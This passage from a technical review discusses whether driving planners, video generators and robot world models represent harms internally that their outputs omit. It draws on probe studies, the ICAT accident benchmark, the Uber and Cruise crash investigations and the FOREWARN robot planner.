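Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, tested three driving planners that generate a path by removing noise: Alpamayo 1.5, ReCogDrive-IL and HDP. For each traffic scene, a planner started 16 candidate paths from different random noise. After the first step, a linear probe used the planner's activations to predict how good each finished path would be relative to the others for that scene. The planner then had to complete only the best-rated candidate. For Alpamayo, which takes 10 steps, this needs 16 + 9 = 25 evaluations of the network instead of 160.

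For Alpamayo, quality is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the recorded car then drove, so lower is better. The other two planners get a score out of 100. This score multiplies marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of marks for time to collision, progress and comfort.

| How the candidate was chosen | Alpamayo, one camera (m) | Alpamayo, four cameras (m) | ReCogDrive-IL (score) | HDP (score) |
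|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.758 | 1.983 | 86.07 | 88.61 |
| True quality of the first preview | 3.409 | 1.452 | 86.15 | 88.75 |
| Best reader of the finished path alone | 3.224 | 1.657 | 86.50 | 88.69 |
| Linear probe after the first step | 3.089 | 1.717 | 87.11 | 89.11 |
| Best finished candidate | 1.670 | 0.684 | 90.09 | 90.87 |

For the second row, Zhang and colleagues decoded the path that each candidate's first estimate implied, graded it against the recorded drive or with the official score, and completed the candidate with the best grade. This gave the preview an advantage that no planner on the road could have, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. The probe's paths were still better in three of the four settings. With four cameras, the graded preview was clearly better, at 1.45 m against 1.72 m for the probe.

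Even a perfect grade of the preview can lose to the probe, because it scores the preview as it stands and the remaining steps can change which candidate is best. The probe was trained to predict the quality of the finished path. A model that reads the preview could be trained to do the same, and under Ghorbani's first check, the probe should be compared with that model. That comparison was not made, so the three wins do not show that the preview lacked the information.

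The third row is closer to a fair comparison, since these readers did learn to predict final quality from the coordinates of the finished path. The probe beat them in the same three settings. But the coordinates don't describe the road, whereas the planner's activations combine the candidate with what the cameras recorded. Zhang and colleagues did not test a reader with both the finished path and the scene.

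The probe's gains are useful but modest, covering between a fifth and a third of the gap between a random choice and the best available candidate. On ReCogDrive-IL, the probe ordered pairs of candidates correctly only 48.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but still improved the average score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it misorders candidates of similar quality but can separate much better ones from much worse ones.

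### Implausible, inaccurate and harmful

None of these quantities is harm. In the reach for the plate, a glass falling off the table and breaking is entirely plausible, so a perfect plausibility probe should rate that future as highly as one in which the glass stays put. If a decoder shows the elbow passing through a glass that remains standing, the probe may flag the preview as impossible. That flag would happen to be helpful, but it would not indicate that the glass is going to fall.

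Average distance from a recorded drive is also a poor measure of danger. A path that stays within 30 cm of the recorded one but clips a cyclist has a far better average than one that moves over by a full lane and touches nobody. Zhang and colleagues' simulated drives with Alpamayo show that average distance and danger do not always fall together. Choosing by the probe raised the overall driving score and reduced how often the car left the road, but collisions went from 40 to 41 in 300 runs with one camera, and from 12 to 14 with four. Differences that small may be chance, but there is no sign that the probe helped the car avoid collisions. The score for the other two planners does include collisions, but a gain of half a point or one point could come from progress or comfort.

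*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) probes for something closer to harm. Its driving data label each frame as hazardous or not, and the researchers trained a probe to predict this label from a world model's latent states. They tested the probe on 5,095 clips, each 2.5 seconds long and starting without a hazard. They report that the model's predicted states contained information about later hazards and did not just repeat the starting state, though they were less informative than states computed from the real later frames. This is evidence that the latent states represent the hazards, but it would take a separate test to find out whether a preview would show them.

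Even if a probe can read a hazard perfectly from a system's internal states, the system may not act on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined two robot control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Linear probes could identify the object named in the instructions from the models' internal states almost without error, but the models did not reliably go for that object.

In other cases, readable information does affect the output. Kneifl and colleagues took videos in which a generator made a ball roll left and regenerated them while pushing the activations in the direction their probe associated with rolling right. In all three generators, this reversed the ball more often than asking for it in the prompt did, and pushing the activations the opposite way never reversed it. They could not do the same for other physical properties. Esmati and colleagues disturbed WAN's layers one at a time.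 The generated video degraded most when they disturbed early layers, around the third to fifth, but possible and impossible events were easiest to tell apart around the twenty-second layer. This evidence is indirect because they measured the damage with their own probes, but it suggests that the most readable layer may not be the one that matters for the output.

A warning light can work with a hazard that the planner ignores, but nobody should trust such a planner to steer clear of it.

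The experiments also provide little evidence about harms like the theft in the vault. The gain in Ghorbani has to vanish by the last step because the fall rate can be calculated from the finished motion. The diamond's location can't be determined from the finished video, so a method that reads the predictor's internal state could keep its advantage through the last step and afterward. The same would be true of a generated driving video that omits an accident, if the generator's internal state represented one. Ghorbani found almost no trace of hidden knowledge about the model's own output, but this gives no reassurance about hidden knowledge of the world.

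A direct test would take its labels from what happens when a robot or a simulator carries out the plan, such as whether a glass breaks. It would compare two readers tuned in the same way, one given the finished preview and the other given both the preview and the latent state. If the second reader predicted the labels better, the preview would be leaving out usable information about a harm. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test, using labels from outside the planner's output, but their readers of the finished path were not given the scene.

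## Video generators that leave out the accident

Accident reports and safety manuals are another source of labels that do not depend on a model's own output. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, first posted in April 2026 and later revised) turns them into 909 test cases for video generators. Each case pairs a picture of a robot in a home, laboratory or factory with an instruction to do something dangerous, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. The instruction describes the robot's actions but not what happens next. In reality, the frost turns to steam so fast that oil sprays out of the pot and may catch fire. In many of the generated videos, no accident happens and the robot keeps cooking.

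### From a safety rule to a test case

Lai and colleagues extracted 350 short records from 88 sources, each with a trigger, a consequence, a precaution and a reference. One record comes from a US Consumer Product Safety Commission experiment in which frosty battered shrimp went into an uncovered pot of oil at about 175°C. Only 42 of the records come from incident reports. The other 308 come from standards and safety guidance, which mostly describe what to avoid. The software turns these into dangerous instructions by looking for the smallest violation of the rule, so "thaw and dry the food first" becomes an instruction to drop the food in frozen.

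For each combination of setting and robot, the software retrieved the five most relevant records. A language model, GPT-5.1, then listed the objects, their layout, the robot's steps and the expected chain of events. An image generator drew the starting scene. People checked every picture and rejected more than a third, for example because the frost wasn't visible or an object was in the wrong place.

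Three certified safety experts later audited 300 of the cases. They judged whether the picture and instruction gave enough information, whether the expected consequence was physically justified, and whether its severity was right. A majority approved 251 cases on all three counts. Dropping the other 49 from the benchmark hardly changed the results.

Each of six systems then produced eight videos per case. Three trained raters, who did not know which system had made which video, scored three things:

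- the starting scene, with 1 if the video kept the conditions that make the action dangerous and 0 if not;
- the risky action, with 1 if the robot clearly carried it out and 0 if not; and
- the consequence, with 1 for the right kind of accident at the right severity, 0.7 for the right kind at the wrong severity, 0.4 for weak signs of it and 0 for none.

If the scene or the action was wrong, the consequence also scored 0, so a video got no credit for a fire that broke out for no reason. For each case, Lai and colleagues kept the video with the best average of the three scores. They counted it as showing the full chain if the scene and action were right and the raters' average for the consequence was at least 0.8.

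### Splashes that never come

| System | Clip length | Cases with scene and action right | Of these, cases with the documented consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 8 s | 515 | 121 (23.5%) |
| Sora 2 | 8 s | 387 | 67 (17.3%) |
| Wan2.5 | 5 s | 330 | 0 |
| SkyReels-V2 14B | 5 s | 283 | 0 |
| WoW-1-Wan-14B-2M | about 5 s | 242 | 0 |
| HunyuanVideo | about 5 s | 229 | 0 |

Google's Veo 3.1 showed the full chain of scene, action and consequence in 121 of 909 cases, or 13.3%. OpenAI's Sora 2 showed it in 7.4%, and the other four systems never did. These figures use the best of eight attempts, so they are higher than a single typical attempt would give. Across all eight attempts, the consequence followed in 14.7% of the Veo videos that had the right scene and action, and in 9.8% of the Sora videos that did.

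Even a perfect generator would sometimes show frozen shrimp frying without a fire, because taking a risk doesn't always lead to an accident. The cases don't include the probability of an accident, but chance can hardly explain a system that shows none of the documented accidents in 330 suitable cases.

Among the selected videos with the right scene and action, 1,385 scored 0 for the consequence. Two new raters watched these videos to check for other plausible accidents that the scoring had not counted. They found such accidents in 117 of the videos. In the other 1,268, the scene continued without harm.

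In 394 cases, Veo got the scene and action right but missed the full consequence. Of these, 156 scored 0 and 238 earned partial credit for an accident that was too mild or only hinted at. Someone checking a preview might still take a small splash of oil as a warning, so the strict score understates how useful Veo's videos could be. This doesn't apply to the four systems with a strict score of zero, whose videos almost never showed even a weak version of the accident.

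How realistic a generated video looks does not indicate whether it leaves out an accident. The 2026 paper *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* includes an example in which a planner chose a better action from a blurry prediction with a smeared robot arm than from a convincing one.

### When the instruction states the outcome

A generator that never shows burning oil may be unable to draw it. To test this, Lai and colleagues added the documented consequence to the instruction for 200 of the cases. Each system again made eight videos per case.

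The systems now depicted the consequence in 84% to 94.5% of cases, with Veo 3.1 the highest. Of the four systems that had scored zero, Wan2.5 reached 92%, and the three run on the researchers' own computers (SkyReels, HunyuanVideo and WoW) reached 84% to 86%. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) used a newer generator, Kling v3 Omni, to produce clips of industrial accidents, falls and breathing distress for a safety benchmark.

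The rates with and without the stated outcome are not directly comparable, because the new test only required the consequence to appear, while the full-chain score also required the right scene, action and severity. But the gap between zero and 84% is much too large to come from the scoring alone. So the generators can draw the accident for most of these hazards, and inability does not explain why they leave it out.

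This does not show that the generators predicted the accident when the instruction left it out. When the instruction gives only the actions, the generator has to predict the fire from the frost on the shrimp, the heat of the oil and the robot's movement. When the instruction also says that the oil ignites, the generator can copy the fire from the text without predicting it, much as Scardecchia and Yang's decoder can copy an obstacle from the starting image.

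The fire missing from the harmless videos could therefore be either unrepresented or unreported. Both are compatible with every score in the test.

A control could at least show how far the generators follow the text regardless of the scene. It would pair the same sentence about burning oil with a picture of thawed, dry shrimp. If fire appeared as often as with the frosted shrimp, the frost would have had no effect on how often the generators showed it.

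Generators do not always follow a stated outcome, either. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the generator Wan2.2 was prompted to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but it showed the robot lifting the carton cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this to training videos in which robots mostly succeed.

### Frozen food and thawed food

Lai and colleagues also built 72 pairs of cases that differ in one condition. In one pair, the robot puts food into hot oil, and the food is frozen in the risky version but thawed and dried in the safe one. Like the two versions of the reach for the plate, such a pair tests whether a system responds to the fact that makes the action dangerous. The researchers counted only pairs in which a system got the scene and the action right in both versions.

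Across 68 such pairs, Veo 3.1 showed an accident in 16 of the risky versions and 2 of the safe ones. Across 52 pairs, Sora 2 showed an accident in 9 of the risky versions and 1 of the safe ones. Both systems therefore respond to the dangerous condition at least some of the time, but in most risky versions they showed no full accident.

The other four systems had between 30 and 43 usable pairs and showed no accident in either version. This doesn't show whether their internal states predicted one, since a state can record frost without predicting its effect in hot oil.

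### Causes the study could not separate

The simplest explanation is that the generators have not learned the physics. One reason could be that their training videos contain few accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) provides evidence for this from a test of driving models on 100 dashcam scenes that all ended in a crash. Each model received one picture from half a second before the collision and the path the car really took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A new model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, predicted a collision in 86%.

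A greater overall tendency to predict collisions does not fully explain the new model's improvement. On uneventful clips from the same collection, it predicted a collision in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for each of the others. Its training also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture with other road users, so the accident videos may not account for the whole improvement.

When Vista and GEM left out a crash, the imagined car most often departed from the trajectory it was supposed to follow, for example by braking. Such a preview shows a safer plan than the one the car is about to carry out. In other videos, the other vehicle vanished or kept pace so that the gap never closed.

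These omissions can change decisions. The same researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy and used the models' predictions to compare braking with driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the comparison favoured braking in all decisions based on the new model's predictions and in 30% of those based on Vista's.

An accident may also be missing by chance, because the generator produces it so rarely that none of eight videos shows it. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such outcomes by changing the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, while keeping the model's instruction the same. A vision-language model checks whether the resulting video shows a named event, such as a spill. The software then adjusts the noise to make a "yes" more likely, while keeping the noise statistically close to ordinary random noise.

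With a robot world model, this raised the share of real failures that appeared in the predictions from 54% to 94%. Coffee beans spilled from an open bag but not from a closed one, so the method was not producing spills indiscriminately. It could make a version of Vista trained on collisions show a crash, but not the original, which had not been trained on them. It would test Lai and colleagues' cases more cleanly than stating the outcome does, because it would look for accidents that the generator could already produce given the actions alone.

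Safety measures are a third possible cause, and they could produce an unreported harm in the strict sense. Developers have good reasons to stop a public video generator from making violent films, and Mei and colleagues list weak safeguards against violent and criminal content among the obstacles to using video models in robotics. But a preview of a dangerous plan has to show any injury or fire the plan would cause.

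Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) show in *Pulling The REINS* how such a conflict could arise. They generated videos from sensitive prompts, used a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and found a direction in the generator's activations that separates the two early in denoising. Adding this direction at a middle layer during the first half of denoising turns a violent video into a related harmless one.

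If a robot's preview came from a generator with this safeguard, the layers before the intervention could represent an injury that the preview doesn't show. A person would be better off with a refusal, which would at least show that something about the plan is unusual. There is no evidence that any of the six systems works this way. Kundu and colleagues targeted content such as violence and sexual material, using prompts that largely asked for it, so the activations in their study may reflect the request as much as any forecast.

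In the told-the-outcome test, the three local systems had no filter that could refuse or alter a request, and they readily generated accidents when the instruction asked for them. This is evidence against the strongest version of the explanation, in which training made them avoid such pictures altogether. Training could still have made them more likely to generate harmless endings whenever the instruction leaves the ending open.

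Moderation is harder to rule out for the hosted systems. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests in the main test, while Veo 3.1 refused 2.1% and Wan2.5 refused 1.1%. Lai and colleagues repeated refused requests until they had eight videos per case, and for 214 cases they reworded Sora's instructions more neutrally. Counting refusals as failures and using only the original wording lowers Sora's rate among cases with the right scene and action from 17.3% to 16.0%, so outright refusals explain little. These figures don't show whether moderation also softened the videos the systems returned.

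Veo 3.1 rewrites every prompt before generating a video, and Lai and colleagues could not turn this off. The rewriting would raise the score if it added "the oil splatters violently" and lower it if it toned down the danger. Veo might therefore treat frozen and thawed food differently partly because a language model predicted the danger and wrote it into the prompt.

Finally, some clips may end too soon to show the accident. According to the source documents, the danger begins within three seconds of the risky action in 94% of the cases, but Lai and colleagues did not measure how much of each clip remained after that action. The two systems that showed accidents made eight-second clips, while the four that showed none made clips of about five seconds.

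Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, found that delays are common even in very simple scenes. They gave six generators the moment when someone lets go of an object. Veo 3.1 and Runway Gen-4.5 showed the release in 96% of clips, but typically 0.94 seconds late for Veo and 1.73 seconds late for Runway. Both worked from a single frame, which may have contributed to the delay. Cosmos-Predict-2.5 never showed the release, and MAGI-1 showed it in one of 48 clips. A longer clip might help a generator that starts late, but probably not one that freezes the scene.

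Clip length probably does not fully explain why the four systems scored zero. When given the outcome, they fitted the accident into their short clips in at least 84% of cases. But that test allowed them to skip part of the action, so they may have gone straight to the accident.

### A probe for the missing fire

Lai and colleagues scored only finished videos, so their results can't show whether a generator that omits an accident fails to represent it or represents it without showing it. Separating the two would require a probe that tries to predict, from the generator's internal states as it makes such a video, whether the accident would follow in reality.

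*Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) came closest to this, but with collisions instead of fires. It tested six interactive video generators, in which a user steers a camera through a scene, by commanding the camera to move into walls and other obstacles. On average, the camera passed through the obstacle or the obstacle disappeared in 74% of the videos.

They then trained a small network to predict from the generators' internal states whether a commanded movement would hit something. The labels came from the true geometry of simulated scenes. For the generator LingBot-World 2.0, the network used states from before the generator had begun the next frames. It missed 2.4% of the dangerous commands and wrongly changed 9.3% of the safe ones. Without the network, the generator went through obstacles or erased them on 89% of the routes. This fell to 4% when the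 network replaced dangerous commands with safe ones.

So a generator's states can contain usable information about a collision that its video fails to show. This is the best evidence so far of an unreported harm in a working video generator. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model "knows, and does not act on what it knows". That is harder to establish, because the states may record only the distance to the wall, and the small network may itself have learned that a two-metre step towards a wall one metre away ends in a collision.

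They also report that a network of the same kind did poorly when given the pixels of the video so far. But a separate depth-estimation program cut LingBot's violations to 2% using the same pixels. So the earlier frames also contained the information, but the small network extracted it poorly. Ghorbani's first check is meant to catch this kind of unequal comparison.

With burning oil, there is a greater risk that the probe infers the accident itself instead of reading the generator's prediction. A probe trained on many scenes with frozen and thawed food could learn that frost near hot oil means "accident" and score perfectly even if the generator predicts no accident. One safeguard would be to train the probe on some kinds of hazard and test it on another, since a probe that had only learned what frost means would fail on a pressurised tank. Lai and colleagues sort their cases into seven kinds,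 including fires, electrical accidents and bursting containers.

A fair comparison would also need equally tuned classifiers, one given the finished video and one given only the starting picture and instruction. Researchers could also push the activations in the direction the probe associates with an accident, as Kneifl and colleagues did with rolling balls. If the oil then caught fire with frozen food but not with thawed food, while the instruction stayed the same, the evidence for an unreported harm would be much stronger.

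SkyReels, HunyuanVideo and WoW are the natural candidates for this experiment because they omitted every documented accident but drew most of them when asked, and anyone can download the models and record their internal states. Only the companies that run Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 can record those models' internal states.

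## Two driverless-car crashes and what the logs show the cars had registered

Investigators can obtain a driverless car's internal records after a serious crash, so outsiders sometimes get to see them. Detailed public accounts of such records exist for two crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman and then dragged her along the street. Both companies changed their software afterwards, so neither crash shows how well driverless cars perform today.

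Neither car planned with an end-to-end learned world model. Cruise used a neural network to predict how other road users would move, but both cars represented their surroundings largely as a list of tracked objects. Each entry gave an object's class, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", its position, its movement and where it might go next. Detection and tracking are still comparable to a world model's encoder, path prediction to its latent dynamics, and a display or alarm to its decoder. An engineer can read the list directly, but would need probes like those of Zhang, Leng and colleagues to read what a learned driving planner represents.

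The log can often show whether a car failed to sense a person, failed to represent them correctly, or predicted the wrong path. In all three cases, the software does not represent the harm. A harm counts as unreported only if the software predicts the collision and nobody is told.

### Tempe, March 2018

The second-by-second record comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road at night. It carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the system reported no sensor failures. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk.

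| Seconds before impact | Class in the log | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
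| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned to its class. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane were generally assigned the goal of following that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The woman's positions over those five seconds show someone walking across the road, but the software could use only a short stretch of them at a time to predict her path.

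The software had another fault besides discarding the history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it had some history to use because the class had not changed since the previous entry, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane. That history covered only a fraction of a second, so the log doesn't show whether a longer one would have outweighed the goal.

Classifying the woman correctly as a pedestrian would have helped only partly. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing. It could have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

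It is less clear why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. But under the rules the NTSB describes, crosswalks affected the goal the system assigned to a pedestrian, not how it classified her. In its later analysis, the NTSB points to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

People crossing mid-block were a familiar hazard. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely saw such crossings, and Uber trained operators to watch for them.

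### The second before the alarm

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in the car's lane, the software still predicted that she would stay where she was. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software detected an imminent collision.

It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The software also planned a gentle slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The operator, who had been streaming a video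 on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

For that one second, the software had predicted the collision but had not warned the operator. An earlier alarm would probably not have let her prevent it, since the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph even under maximum braking. But braking at once could have made the impact less severe.

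The tablet beside the operator could not have warned her either. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, it showed the route and the car's own movement. The car had enough data to mark an object on the left from 5.6 seconds before impact. But if the tablet had also drawn the predicted paths, they would have looked reassuring until 1.5 seconds before impact, because they would have shown the object standing still or staying in its own lane. A trail of the object's past positions, which the path predictor discarded, would have been more useful because it would have shown the object moving towards the car's lane.

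The operator would have had a better view through the windscreen. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise commissioned an outside investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex. Cruise (2024) filed both with a California regulator, with much of the annex blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and criticises some of their conclusions.

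The Cruise car began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. She crossed its lane on a crosswalk, against the signal, and stopped in the next lane in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Cruise car accelerated while she was still in its lane because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked both paths for conflicts with its own route, but Exponent found that it did not consider that the Nissan might hit her. Two seconds later the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

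Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software was tracking and classifying the pedestrian only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The car then braked because it detected an unidentified object in the space ahead. Koopman calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" because the car behaved as though it had no record of the person another car had just struck a few feet away.

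Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have stopped in time. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed 6.5 metres ahead of it. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, 2.9 seconds before impact. Koopman's view that there was time to stop fits Exponent's calculation better. Exponent's conclusion is more plausible for human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

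### Why the car pulled over

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly six metres (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph.

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where something had hit the car. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop, whereas the side impact it mistakenly detected called for pulling over to the outermost lane. It inferred the location from the tracked position of the object just before impact. At that moment, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidars used for this tracking. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent outward towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

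The software classified her intermittently and had the wrong location. The intermittent classification made no difference here, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

The car still should not have needed to pull over, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place where the car had stopped.

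A wide-angle camera on the left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The anti-lock brakes reacted as a front wheel ran over her, and two seconds after the car started moving again, a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The resulting mismatch between the wheels made the software report a fault and stop the car, but it had not registered that anyone was trapped. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres if the fault had not stopped it.

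People watching remotely had better information than the software. Koopman's timeline shows that Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one of them reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant to confirm this.

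Live video can show a person something the software failed to register, just as a path drawn over a camera image can reveal a glass that an encoder left out. But the car moved without waiting for anyone's approval, so the assistants saw the danger too late to prevent the dragging.

### Sorting the lapses

| Crash | Lapse | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The software lists the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Sensed but not correctly registered |
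| Tempe | The software expects her to stand still or follow the lane | Registered but wrongly projected forward |
| Tempe | The software predicts the collision a second before the alarm sounds | Projected but not shown |
| San Francisco | The software does not consider that the Nissan may hit the woman | Registered but wrongly projected forward |
| San Francisco | Tracking becomes intermittent after the Nissan hits her | Sensed but not reliably registered |
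| San Francisco | The car's own body hides most of her from the lidars | Not sensed by the lidars |
| San Francisco | The software takes a frontal impact for a side impact | Sensed but not correctly registered |
| San Francisco | The software does not track the legs that a camera records | Sensed but not registered |

The mislabelled lane edge fits none of these stages, because it was an error in a stored map, not in what the car sensed or predicted that night. The San Francisco lapses also show that what a car registers can depend on the sensor. At the moment of impact, most of the woman's body was out of the lidars' view, but a camera still recorded her legs.

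In both crashes, one error led to another. In Tempe, each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it erased the history it needed for a good prediction, and the late prediction left little time for a warning. In San Francisco, the blocked lidar view led the car to misjudge the pedestrian's position, and therefore the point of impact, and then to pull over. Blaming either crash on a single stage would leave out faults that could cause another crash.

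### What Uber and Cruise changed

Uber mainly fixed how its software predicted objects' paths. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber then ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking with more than four seconds left. This was Uber's own simulation. The software also included other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

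Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. These changes affected how the car responded after it predicted a collision. The company put a second person back in each test car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Both measures make it more likely that someone notices what the software has missed.

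Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber also changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on, which gave the car a second source of warnings.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, more than two seconds earlier than Uber's alarm. Even if the driver had not reacted, automatic braking would have avoided the crash in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system did not rely on Uber's list of objects, so it could work when that list was wrong, much as Mootz and colleagues' separate safety encoder could detect a block that the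 planner's encoder had omitted.

Cruise's recall was narrower. Its filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, covered the collision detection subsystem in all 950 of its driverless cars. That subsystem had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact, so the recall addressed how the car registered a collision that had already happened. The failure to foresee that the Nissan would hit the woman arose earlier, in prediction and planning. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that Cruise said more broadly that it had updated its software to deal with the underlying issues. On the basis of the recall, NHTSA closed its investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians.

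### What a list of objects leaves open

A log can show whether an object had an entry at a given moment, how the software classified it, and where the software expected it to go. It doesn't record everything the software computed before making the entry.

The network that processed the left camera's pictures in San Francisco may have responded strongly to the woman's legs, but not strongly enough to start a track, or it may have hardly responded at all. The list would have looked the same in either case. If the response was strong, the network represented the legs but its output left them out, so a lapse that looks unrepresented from the list could have been represented in the network and not reported. The brief detection suggests that some information got through, but finding out how much would require probing the network itself.

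Investigators also can't determine from the logs why an entry was wrong. The Tempe log shows each change in classification from vehicle to bicycle to "other", but not which features of the lidar data caused it.

In a more recent crash, it is hard to tell what the car had registered because no log has been published. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, describes how she got out of a car waiting in a queue and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. It gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph but does not include how the car classified objects or what paths it predicted, and it does not determine the cause.

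Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked to under 6 mph before contact. A log could show whether the Waymo had also detected her earlier, as she got out of the car, and what it then predicted when she disappeared from view.

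## Robots given a second readout of their predictions

Investigators could read the Uber and Cruise logs because both cars kept lists of objects. A learned world model has no such list, so anyone who wants more from its predictions than the usual preview has to build another readout. Researchers have built readouts that describe predictions in words, score their risk, or draw pictures for planners that otherwise produce none. The harms a readout can detect depend on whether it reads the latent states or the finished pictures, and whether it also reads the live camera images.

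### Descriptions written from latent states

A robot trained on human demonstrations can often generate a good plan without reliably choosing it. When it has to serve a guest a cup of water, it may grip the handle or put its fingers inside the cup. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, describe FOREWARN, which chooses between such plans in four steps:

1. The robot's controller generates 100 plans from the current camera images, and software merges them into six.
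2. For each of the six, a DreamerV3 world model predicts 64 latent states, which cover about four seconds. The software keeps 16 of them.
3. An added layer converts the 16 states into inputs for a vision-language model, in place of the images it normally receives. The model then writes a sentence about the outcome, such as that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
4. The same vision-language model compares the six sentences with the user's instruction and picks a plan.

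For the third step, Wu and colleagues manually wrote descriptions of recorded runs. They used the descriptions to train the added layer and a small fraction of the vision-language model's parameters, and left the world model unchanged.

In 20 trials per task on a real robot arm, choosing plans with FOREWARN raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for picking up a bag of crisps without crushing them, and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork into a bowl. A simple classifier trained to label predicted latent states as success or failure did equally well.

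The classifier failed when the instructions changed. In one test, the user mentioned that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grip the rim. FOREWARN succeeded in 80% of trials and the classifier in none, because the classifier had been trained on labels that marked a grip on the handle as a success. FOREWARN describes what will happen before judging whether that is acceptable, so it needs no new labels when there is a new reason to avoid the handle.

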